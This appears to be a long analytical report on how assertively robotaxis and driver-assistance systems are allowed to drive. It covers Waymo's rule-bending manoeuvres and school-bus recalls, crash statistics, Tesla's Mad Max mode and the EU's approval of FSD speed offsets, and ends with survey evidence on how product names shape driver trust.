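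Most people on the street benefit when a robotaxi does this manoeuvre well, because the passenger and everyone queuing behind save minutes. Waymo benefits too, since a stuck car earns nothing and irritates the city. The added risk falls mainly on oncoming drivers and on people crossing near the truck, but it is small if the car waits for a long enough gap. The case for the manoeuvre seems good, even though it breaks a rule.

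### Moving off behind a pedestrian

Marc Schreiber was walking to the gym when a Waymo stopped for him at a crosswalk. As soon as he had passed the front of the car, it began to accelerate. "I was taken off guard," he told Bindley.

This habit may not always be illegal in California, though SFist described it as technically illegal. State law requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian in a crosswalk and to take due care for the pedestrian's safety, but it does not specify how far away the pedestrian must be before the car may move. Georgia, where Waymo also operates, has a stricter law that requires drivers to remain stopped while the pedestrian is on their half of the road or within one lane of it. The same rolling start could therefore be lawful in San Francisco but unlawful in Atlanta.

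Many human drivers creep forward as a pedestrian clears the bumper. A careful driver waits until the person is well past, because people drop things and turn back, and a child may be following. If the pedestrian has one more 12-foot lane to cross at 4 feet per second, waiting until the road is empty takes three seconds.

Almost all of that saving goes to the passenger and Waymo, while the pedestrian is frightened and put at some added risk. The risk may be tiny, since the car's sensors cover all sides and its brakes respond quickly. But the pedestrian can't tell what the car has detected, and a frightened person may jump back or stumble. This is much harder to defend than passing the truck, because the delay it avoids is so short.

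Complaints about crosswalks also predate the new policy. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarised a test by a *Washington Post* columnist who recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk. According to Slashdot, Waymo replied that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", such as forward motion, when deciding whether to stop. A car may therefore keep going because a pedestrian has hesitated at the kerb to see whether it will stop.

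### The U-turn in San Bruno

One night in September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, watched a Waymo make a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign. They turned on their lights and it pulled over. A Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker and promised to look into it. The officers could not write a ticket, because under California law at the time there was no driver to cite.

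This is better evidence than an anecdote because two officers saw the turn, but no court or agency examined it. It is also not a good example of assertive driving, because the software may have missed the sign. No other rule required the U-turn, and Waymo has not explained it.

### The school buses

The official record is much fuller on school buses. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. On October 17 NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles. The Austin school district documented 19 illegal passes (Michigan Public, 2025). In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

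Waymo explained the cause in its December 10 recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its software to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On August 20, 2025, it released a version that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. A car running that version could stop correctly for a school bus, then calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

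Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company rolled out a fix between November 5 and 17. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

This is the closest the official record comes to supporting the critics. The priority-vehicle feature predated the August release, and Waymo does not attribute the failure to its assertiveness policy. But the feature had a similar purpose, to keep the cars from obstructing others. Once software can weigh that purpose against a duty to stay stopped, a wrong prediction about what a bus will do can send a car past children. A simpler rule, to stay stopped while the red lights flash, would not have failed in this way.

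The August release cannot explain every violation. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), which suggests that at least one came before the release. The fix did not end the problem, as officials in Austin pointed to at least three passes after November 17 (The Washington Times, 2025).

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district also wanted Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo passed another Austin bus at 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, as students were boarding. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question asking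 whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This sequence does not look like impatience. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had been adequate. The agency wrote that most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

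The fix did not stop the illegal passes, but it may have reduced them. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months, whereas NHTSA may have counted later incidents over most of a school year. If, for example, 40% of the incidents happened in those two months and 60% in the next six school months, the monthly rate would have halved even though most incidents came after the fix. NHTSA has not released the total, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual change.

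### The warning about first responders

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to every developer of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and ambulances (NHTSA 2026). He described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. He rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare, asked companies to put resources into the problem immediately, and promised meetings by the end of the month.

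The letter names no company and gives no counts, so it cannot be used to compare Waymo with its competitors. It also does not settle the argument about assertiveness, because a car that drives into an emergency scene is too assertive or has not recognised the scene, while one that stops in front of an ambulance may well be too timid.

Waymo's record since then is mixed. Its June recall covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis, according to Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, but the closed-lane incidents of October and November show that it did not solve the problem. Waymo's halt to freeway rides, which it extended nationwide, was its second of the year in California, Potter noted. The car that tried to pass the highway patrol on Interstate 280 briefly used the shoulder, and of everything in the official record, this looks the most like impatient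 driving. Waymo had already updated its software to obey police hand signals when it filed that recall in November, according to Rivers, but it is too early to know whether the update works.

### Crash rates and insurance claims

Waymo responds to most of this by citing its crash record, which is very good. Its latest figures, published in September 2026, cover 270 million driverless miles through June in five metropolitan areas. Compared with human drivers, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, 82% fewer with any injury, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

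The method is clearest in the earlier figures, which cover 170.7 million miles through December 2025. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of fault. For the human benchmark, it uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most. It also raises the human any-injury rate to account for crashes not reported to police.

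| Type of crash, through December 2025 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 38 | 3 | 92% | 77% to 98% |
| Any injury | 666 | 122 | 82% | 78% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 66 | 5 | 92% | 82% to 98% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 102 | 57 | 44% | 28% to 58% |

The intervals are rough calculations from the counts. They cover only chance variation and treat the human benchmark as exact, but only a very large benchmark error could turn an 82% reduction into an increase.

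Waymo's researchers wrote the studies behind this method, and the company chose the comparison. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. However, the studies were peer reviewed, and Waymo publishes the underlying data so others can check the results. Waymo also concedes that it has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

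The reinsurer Swiss Re found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers' cars. Compared with newer cars with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Sellers called this an external analysis in *Robotaxi hooligans*, but Waymo describes it as a collaboration. Liability claims are a useful check because they depend partly on who was to blame. However, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insurance pricing, dates the Swiss Re study to 2024, before Waymo changed its cars' driving style, so the study covers only the more timid cars.

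### Why a low crash rate does not settle the question

Waymo's cars have no driver who might be drunk or texting, and their sensors cover every direction at once. Those advantages could keep their crash rate far below the human rate even if the more assertive driving style had made them somewhat more dangerous. Suppose the rate of injury crashes was 0.60 per million miles under the old style and is 0.75 under the new one. The rate would have risen by 25%, but the advertised reduction from a human benchmark of 3.90 would fall only from 85% to 81%.

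Crash rates also leave out illegal driving that happens not to hurt anyone. The school-bus passes in the recall filing would not appear in the table, because none caused a collision.

As with Uber's test cars, some of Waymo's crashes may come from too much caution. Front-to-rear crashes account for nearly half of its injury crashes and show a much smaller improvement than the other types in the table. But the figures do not separate out the crashes in which another driver hit the Waymo from behind.

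Waymo pools all its software versions in these statistics, but its successive totals allow a rough comparison over time. It counted 544 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark by the end of 2025 and 841 fewer by June 2026, an 82% reduction in both cases. Allowing for rounding, the reduction over the miles added in between must have been about 81% to 84%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a much earlier Waymo study, of 7.1 million miles, found an 80% reduction.

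There is thus no sign that injuries rose as the cars became more assertive, but this is only mildly reassuring. The 2025 total already includes months of the newer driving style, the later totals add Atlanta, and the early study used a somewhat different benchmark. Because of chance, the true injury rate in the added miles could also be anywhere from a third lower than before to a fifth higher.

### What a proper comparison would need

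A good before-and-after study would compare software versions on the same streets at the same times of day. Waymo could do this. It rolled out the school-bus fix over 12 days, so cars with the old and new software shared the roads for part of that time. Rolling out a more assertive version in the same way would come close to an experiment.

However, injury crashes are too rare to give the answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.60 to 0.75 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would need about 470 million miles on each version. At the 4 million miles a week reported in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026), driving that far on both versions would take more than four years.

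Near misses are much more common, and the cars' sensors already record the data needed to count them. Waymo could measure how close its cars come to pedestrians when they move off, how often an oncoming driver has to brake while a Waymo passes a truck, and how often a driver behind brakes hard because the Waymo has hesitated. Sellers advises insurers to ask for incident rates by software version, and regulators could ask for the same.

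Without such figures, Waymo's best argument is that a more assertive service could replace more human driving. Its cars have about 3.2 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would. If the assertive style added 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would offset them by replacing about 3% more human driving. A service that keeps blocking streets may never be allowed to grow, so by this argument excessive caution also leads to injuries, because it leaves more of the driving to humans.

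Critics can accept all of that and still object that Waymo's advantage over human drivers comes mostly from attention and good sensors, which a more patient Waymo would also have. The relevant comparison is therefore between the assertive Waymo and the patient one, and Waymo has published no such comparison. Critics can also object that avoiding crashes elsewhere does not compensate a person whom a Waymo hits in a crosswalk.

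The argument from scale strongly supports letting robotaxis pass stopped trucks, because a robotaxi that cannot pass one will block a street for minutes at a time. It is a weak argument for not waiting at crosswalks, where the wait is about three seconds and hardly anyone but the passenger would notice. Waymo could let its cars keep passing stopped trucks but have them wait at crosswalks.

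## Tesla's speeding settings in the United States and Europe

Waymo decides how assertively its robotaxis drive, but Tesla leaves part of that decision to its customers. Owners who use FSD, its supervised driving system, can choose a setting that takes the car above the speed limit. In the United States, Tesla could release such settings without prior approval, and it has to withdraw them only if they are found to be a safety defect. In the European Union, Tesla needed approval first, and several governments objected to the speeding.

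### The rolling-stop recall

Tesla had built a traffic violation into FSD before. From October 2020, early versions could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. They could do so only if every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less and the car had a clear view with no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many human drivers also roll through stops when the junction is empty.

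After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. It knew of no crash or injury that the feature had caused, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, denied there had been a safety problem.

Musk may have been right about the record up to then, but stopping instead of rolling through gives the car a second chance to detect someone its cameras missed, such as a child on a bicycle. The recall also went ahead even though a human driver was supervising at each stop sign and was legally responsible for stopping.

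### Mad Max mode

Until the autumn of 2025, American owners could set how far above the speed limit FSD would drive. Electrek reported that version 14, released that October, replaced this setting with fixed profiles. There are now five profiles, Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max, which according to Just Auto range from driving under the limit to exceeding it aggressively. Tesla said in its release notes that Mad Max would drive faster and change lanes more often than Hurry.

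Tesla also reposted a social media message about the new mode. The message praised the car for weaving through traffic "at an incredible pace" and added, "If you are running late, this is the mode for you", according to Shepardson (2025), in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode*. Tesla did not write those words, but it chose to share them with its followers. They are a promise about how the car will drive, and that promise is hard to fulfil unless the car goes faster or overtakes more than it otherwise would.

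Drivers soon reported that cars in this mode exceeded speed limits. The technology columnist Larry Magid, who owns a Model 3, wrote that Mad Max reportedly reached 85 mph while weaving between lanes. In *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, Magid describes avoiding Mad Max but trying the other four modes, and worrying about danger and speeding tickets in two of them. These accounts are anecdotal. Tesla's cars record their speed, so the company could publish how often each mode exceeds the limit and by how much, but it does not seem to have done so.

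On a 20-mile freeway trip, driving at 85 mph instead of 65 saves a little over four minutes.

NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the Mad Max mode. Shepardson reported that the agency also said the person at the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving and obeying traffic laws. The agency does not appear to have announced any action against the mode since.

### The investigation of traffic violations

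NHTSA was already investigating FSD for breaking traffic laws. The investigation, which it opened on October 7, 2025, covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, which include 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

Most of the reports concern red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. In six crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles, and four of those crashes injured someone. At least some of the cars stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem. Other cars moved into an oncoming lane, sometimes with little notice to the driver.

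Violations such as pulling out on red look like mistakes, because nobody would design a car to do that. Tesla did intend its Mad Max mode to drive fast, and the investigation may never address deliberate speeding. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla on December 3, defines the alleged defect as responding to traffic signals, signs or lane markings in a way that may break the law. That definition could cover ignoring speed-limit signs, but the letter's examples are red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railroad crossings.

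By the time of that letter, complaints had risen from 44 to 62. NHTSA asked Tesla to state, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. It extended the deadline for answers from January 19, 2026, to February 23 so that Tesla could review more than 8,000 records of potential violations, according to Jain (2026), in *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe*. Many of those records may turn out not to show violations.

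The investigation was still open that spring, and NHTSA does not seem to have closed or upgraded it since. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns a different investigation, into cars that failed to detect that glare or fog had degraded their cameras. The agency upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026. Electrek explained that this is usually the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

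### Whether the driver's responsibility answers the objection

NHTSA's remark about Mad Max is correct as a statement of traffic law. A police officer who stops a speeding Tesla will ticket the person in the driver's seat.

The driver's responsibility, though, does not rebut the objection that Tesla should not have sold Mad Max. As with the imaginary Glide advertisement, a jury could blame a crash on both the driver, for letting the car do 85 in a 65 zone, and Tesla, for offering a setting that people would foreseeably use as advertised.

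The rolling-stop recall makes NHTSA's position harder to defend. Drivers were as responsible for obeying stop signs in January 2022 as they were for obeying speed limits in October 2025. If their responsibility had been a sufficient answer, the recall would have been unnecessary.

NHTSA could reply that speeding is easier to supervise. The car speeds up gradually, and the driver can see the speed on the screen and slow down by touching the brake. When the agency opened its investigation of traffic violations, it said it would focus on whether unexpected actions by FSD "forestall the driver's supervision". Holding a steady 80 mph does not do that, though pulling out on a red light may well. Almost every car can exceed the speed limit, and nobody treats it as a defect that ordinary cruise control will hold 85 mph if the driver sets it there.

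The comparison with cruise control would have worked better before version 14. Cruise control holds the speed the driver sets, such as 85 mph, whereas a driver who selects Mad Max chooses a driving style and the software sets the speed. The driver can still overrule the software, but only after noticing the speed it has set.

Higher speed also leaves a supervising driver less time to respond. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car stops in about 340 feet from 65 mph and about 525 feet from 85 mph. A driver supervising Mad Max therefore has to spot trouble much further ahead, while the car is also changing lanes more often. Tesla still leaves the driver fully responsible for this harder task.

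### Robotaxis in school zones

Tesla also runs a small robotaxi service, and a statement about the human behind the wheel cannot apply to it. On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that these cars exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers about 1,000 2026 Model Ys and Cybercabs with the automated driving system engaged.

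The evidence so far is thin. The petitioner supplied three links to video footage, and NHTSA counts four incidents and no crashes. The agency opened its evaluation on October 9 to decide whether to grant the petition, but this does not mean it believes the allegation. It had not decided by mid-October, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

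If the videos are accurate, the software may have missed a sign or failed to work out that the school's hours had begun. It may also have learned to speed. In *Article 39*, its submission to European regulators, Tesla describes FSD as a neural network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". If the robotaxis learn in the same way, some of the drivers they imitate may have driven slightly too fast past schools.

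Whatever the cause, Tesla would have trouble shifting responsibility to anyone else. A passenger in the back seat cannot supervise the car, and the Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Some robotaxis carry a safety monitor, but this is a precaution Tesla takes, not a duty of the customer.

The same issue will arise for private owners if Tesla brings unsupervised FSD to their cars in 2027, as it has promised. An owner who selects the Mad Max profile and then goes to sleep would have requested the speeding but would not be the driver. Tesla could no longer argue that the driver is responsible, so it would have to remove the faster profiles from unsupervised driving or defend them on their merits.

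### The Dutch approval

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD on April 10, 2026, after testing it for more than 18 months. Tesla needed an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation, which lets a national authority approve new technology that is incompatible with existing rules if it is at least as safe as those rules require. Such an approval is provisional and at first covers only the authority's own country. Other member states can choose to accept it, and all of them eventually vote on whether it should apply across the EU.

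Tesla asked for five exemptions from UN Regulation 171, which governs this kind of driver assistance. Four concerned manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, driving without hands on the wheel, and sideways forces in bends. The fifth would let the system raise its maximum speed to suit the surrounding traffic, even above the speed limit it had detected.

European Teslas do not have Mad Max or the other American profiles. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) describes the two other speed functions they have. Contextual Max Speed adjusts automatically to the flow of traffic. Speed Offset lets the driver choose a margin above the posted limit, and this margin could at first be as high as 50%.

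By mid-June, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had followed the Netherlands. Nearly a dozen countries have now done so, most of them small.

### The objections to speeding

Some of the officials who would vote had not expected Tesla to allow speeding. On April 15, Hans Nordin, an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency, wrote in an email that he was "quite surprised" Tesla allowed it and argued that regulators should not permit it. Reuters obtained this and other emails through public records requests, and ARY News carried its report as *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026). A Finnish official asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. Other comments were favorable. A Danish regulator thought the cars had done very well in Copenhagen's rush hour.

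On April 30, a second Swedish body, the Swedish Transport Administration, wrote to the EU committee that will vote on the system, recommending a vote against FSD unless Tesla removed the ability to exceed speed limits. It argued that automated systems able to "systematically exceed legal speed limits" would undermine both the law and the safety benefits people expect from automation. The letter is only a recommendation, because the Transport Agency casts Sweden's vote.

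The argument depends largely on the word "systematically". A human who drifts up to 56 in a 50 zone has usually stopped paying attention to the speedometer, whereas every car with the offset switched on exceeds the limit on every street, all day.

On September 29, 2026, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, published *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*. The group argued that the offset was unlawful and asked the European Commission and the member states to reject both speed functions.

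Tesla's submission gives the legal objection some support. Its fifth exemption request covers the automatic function, which suggests that the function would otherwise break Regulation 171. None of the five requests mentions a margin that the driver sets. The offset also seems a poor fit for an exemption meant for new technology, since a car can drive 10% over the limit without a neural network, and a car that uses one can still be held to a set speed. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has also needed a system that responds, typically with a warning, when the driver exceeds the speed limit. Approving a setting for exceeding the limit would seem inconsistent with that requirement.

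### What the margins permit

On November 3, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested. The largest cut the maximum speed margin from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The stopping distances below assume a 1.5-second reaction time and braking at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road.

| Posted limit | Margin | Highest speed | Stopping distance |
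|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | None | 50 km/h | 35 m |
| 50 km/h | 10% | 55 km/h | 40 m |
| 50 km/h | 50% | 75 km/h | 62 m |
| 120 km/h | None | 120 km/h | 129 m |
| 120 km/h | 10% | 132 km/h | 151 m |
| 120 km/h | 50% | 180 km/h | 254 m |

The 180 km/h figure is only a calculation, and any separate cap on the system's top speed would lower it. The 75 km/h figure is more troubling because it applies to ordinary city streets.

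Suppose a child runs into the road 35 metres ahead. On the same assumptions, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops just in time. At 55 km/h it hits the child at about 29 km/h, and at 75 km/h it has barely begun to brake and hits the child at about 70 km/h. The cut to 10% therefore removed most of the danger. In exchange for the remaining risk, a driver saves 33 seconds over five kilometres by travelling at 55 km/h instead of 50.

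The margin also depends on the software's reading of the limit, which can be wrong. A Belgian safety group found that the system often misreads speed limits, according to a September report in Claims Journal. If the car mistakes a 50 zone for a 70 zone and adds 10%, it will aim for 77.

### Tesla's case for matching traffic

Drivers who support some speeding usually cite the speed of surrounding traffic. A columnist at Electrek wrote that nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 in a 50 zone when everyone else is doing 60. This is a fair point, because a car going much slower than the traffic around it encourages tailgating and impatient overtaking, and the drivers behind it will blame the software.

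Tesla tested its automatic function against this standard. It took 708 random samples from its European test cars when they were driving above the speed limit they had detected, with at least one other vehicle ahead or behind. Excluding slow traffic left 680 samples. In 98% of these, the Tesla was travelling at or below the median speed of the vehicles around it.

This result is weaker than it sounds because a car cannot go faster than the one ahead in its lane for long without hitting it, so many of the samples could hardly have come out differently. The study also covered only moments when there was other traffic, so it cannot justify an offset that also works on empty streets, where there is no flow to match.

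Tesla's better argument for the automatic function is that the detected limit is sometimes too low. If the car misreads a 100 km/h limit as 60, driving with the traffic corrects the mistake and breaks no law. Some of the 680 samples may have been lawful driving of this kind, although Tesla does not say how many. But it would be better for the car to read signs correctly, and until it does, a driver who adds a margin to the detected limit makes some errors worse.

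The traffic-flow argument also weakens as such cars become more common, because cars that match the prevailing speed help to maintain it. A single Tesla that keeps to 50 holds up a few people, but if a third of the cars on the road kept to 50, traffic would flow at about 50 and there would be no faster traffic to match.

Even in the columnist's example, the new margin does not help much, because a Tesla with a 10% offset would drive at 55 while everyone else drove at 60.

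### The approving authorities' case

RDW bases its approval on the argument that the system as a whole is safe and that the driver is in charge of it, not on the speed functions. It stresses that a car with FSD "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. Estonia's transport officials approved FSD for the same reason, although they were still concerned about speeding. Denmark's road authority says drivers are fully responsible, including for keeping to the speed limit. InsideEVs reported that Tesla defended the offset by saying that the human is ultimately in control and can take over at any time.

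A Danish driver could therefore receive a fine for using a setting that the authorities have approved, at a margin they have also approved.

The safety evidence is extensive but hard for outsiders to assess. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own over more than 3,000 hours and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. It now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of annually. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system available "without any relevant incidents".

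RDW does not define "relevant incident", and 24 million kilometres (about 15 million miles) is a short distance for judging safety. At the American average of roughly one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would probably have covered it without a death too. Tesla's European test cars had no collisions caused by FSD in about a million miles, but according to Tesla, the employees who drove manually to collect training data had no collisions in nearly two million.

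Tesla has far more data from North America. It reports that cars using FSD have 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It concedes that these figures do not control for traffic, weather or time of day, any of which could affect when people switch the system on. Even a low crash rate for the whole system does not justify each of its settings, because FSD might crash less often without the offset.

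ETSC had asked RDW to publish its evidence. In a letter to the European Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), ETSC objected that research had found no convincing safety benefit from assisted driving beyond that of the crash-avoidance systems already required in European cars. It also cited the American investigations. RDW had said that the European and American versions of FSD are not comparable. That is a reasonable answer to the point about the investigations, but if it is right, Tesla can't make much use of its American crash rates in Europe either.

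RDW says it cannot always release what manufacturers give it because some of it is commercially sensitive. Its general manager told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April but "at least as safe" in June, and did not explain the difference.

### The new name and the December vote

The changes of November 3 also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. According to RDW, the new name will appear on the car's display, in the manual and in all other information for the driver. Nordin had asked in January whether the old name might mislead consumers about what the system could do, and California's regulators had already criticized Tesla for it. Tesla also tightened its monitoring of drivers.

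These concessions were meant to win the votes Tesla still needed. EU-wide approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, together containing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention does not count as support. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's people, so if both withheld their support, almost every other country would have to vote in favor.

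France had been among the most vocal critics, but its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced on December 4 that it would vote yes, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France has asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads and to respond promptly to drivers' feedback.

The vote may take place on December 15, 2026. The committee discussed the application at two earlier meetings without voting, and this is the first agenda to mention a possible vote (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reported that the Commission still wants further safety changes before it grants approval. If the member states reject the application, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months, and the other national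 approvals will lapse with it.

### Approval before sale and recall afterwards

The European procedure has changed Tesla's product more than the American one has. In less than seven months, Tesla cut the speed margin by four-fifths, monitored drivers more closely and dropped a name it had used for years. Sweden and France only had to signal that they might vote no, and nobody had to prove a defect or wait for a crash. In the United States, there has been no public finding about Mad Max mode more than a year after NHTSA asked about it.

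The burden of proof explains much of the difference. Tesla had to persuade European regulators that its system was safe enough, so delay hurt Tesla, whose European sales had fallen 27% in 2025. NHTSA has to show that a car already on the road is defective, and it needs Tesla's records to do so. Delay in the United States hurts Tesla very little, because it can keep selling the feature.

Approval before sale did not by itself stop the 50% margin. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it, and Dutch drivers could use it from April until the autumn. Governments that had not tested the car themselves, and were less inclined to trust the tests, stopped it in a second check. This second check matters because a manufacturer can choose which country's authority to approach first.

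Prior approval also delays any benefit the system brings. One Norwegian owner wrote to regulators that refusing FSD could lead to deaths, a reasonable concern if Tesla's crash figures are even partly right. The letter was one of many that arrived after Musk encouraged customers to press for approval, and a Tesla policy manager later apologized to a Norwegian official for the number of emails. The procedure is also secretive, and ETSC complained that it had no formal way to put questions to the committee. By contrast, NHTSA publishes its complaint counts, its letters and the petitions it receives, and some of what ETSC knew about FSD's failures came from those documents.

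A recall can be quick when the regulator is determined. Within weeks of its first meeting with NHTSA about rolling stops, Tesla agreed to remove the feature, although it had by then been on the road for 15 months. Software updates have made this kind of recall cheap, which is good for safety once someone has found a problem. But a company also risks little by releasing a doubtful feature and waiting to see whether anyone objects, if the worst outcome is an update that turns the feature off and it still keeps the sales it made.

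If the offset survives the European vote, the EU will have approved a car that does 55 in a 50 zone, and it might then have to write that permission into the rules for all carmakers. Once the Commission authorizes an exempted technology, EU law requires it to start adapting the ordinary rules to match, which here means proposing amendments to UN Regulation 171. Other carmakers would also have good grounds to ask for an offset. In the United States, NHTSA has merely not stopped Tesla from selling cars that speed, and it could still decide to act.

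## What product names lead drivers to believe and do

The safety of a Level 2 car depends on its human supervisor as well as its software, so an advertisement can make the car more dangerous without changing how the software drives. A buyer hears the name Full Self-Driving, concludes that the car can handle almost anything, watches the road less, and reacts late when the software makes a mistake. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) describes a survey in which transport specialists ranked misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-car features above mechanical problems as risks to road safety.

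Critics call this kind of marketing autonowashing, by analogy with greenwashing. Liza Dixon's 2020 paper *Autonowashing* defines the term as making unverified or misleading claims that "misrepresent the appropriate level of human supervision" a product needs. Dixon also includes people who unknowingly repeat such claims (quoted by O'Toole, *Word*, 2021, on a mailing list about American English). A journalist or an owner can therefore autonowash by accident, which makes the term less useful in court, where it matters who made the claim.

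### The cost of a late reaction

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres during each second of inattention. If a stationary car is 97 metres ahead, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops just short of it. A driver who takes one second longer to react hits it at about 71 km/h.

The extra second does no harm unless something goes wrong at that moment, so most inattentive drivers get home safely. Crashes are too rare to reveal much about the effects of product names, and researchers have mostly studied the steps that lead up to a crash.

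Researchers have measured some of the steps between a product's name and a crash better than others. Surveys have tested whether names change beliefs, and one road experiment tested whether a product description changes reaction time. The evidence linking trust to attention is mostly correlational. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* cites research in which drivers who trusted the automation too much looked at the road less, and *Do you trust me?* cites studies that link higher trust to slower takeovers or none at all. But trust may not be the cause, because people who are inattentive anyway may also be more trusting. Nobody seems to have traced the effect of a name alone through to a crash.

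### What people think the names permit

The cleanest test of names is a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Interviewers asked each driver about two names chosen at random from five, without mentioning the brands or describing the systems (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*).

Autopilot, the name of an older Tesla system, misled people most. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names tested. About 800 people judged each name, so the 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance. More people thought hands-free driving was safe with Autopilot than with Cadillac's Super Cruise, even though Autopilot required hands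 on the wheel and Super Cruise did not.

Participants were randomly assigned, so those who judged Autopilot are unlikely to have been more reckless than the others. But many of them must have known that Autopilot was Tesla's. Cui, Tu and Itoh (2023), in *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, found that people who trusted a car brand also had more initial trust in fully automated driving. Part of the gap may therefore come from what people thought of Tesla.

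*What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports a more recent British survey, which Moss, Behailu and Jordan of the polling company Ipsos conducted for the Department for Transport in March 2025. They asked 2,186 adults how much attention each system requires when it is on. The correct answer for all the names below is full attention.

| Name | No attention | Some attention | Full attention | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
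| Full Self-Driving | 12% | 32% | 33% | 23% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 4% | 39% | 36% | 21% |
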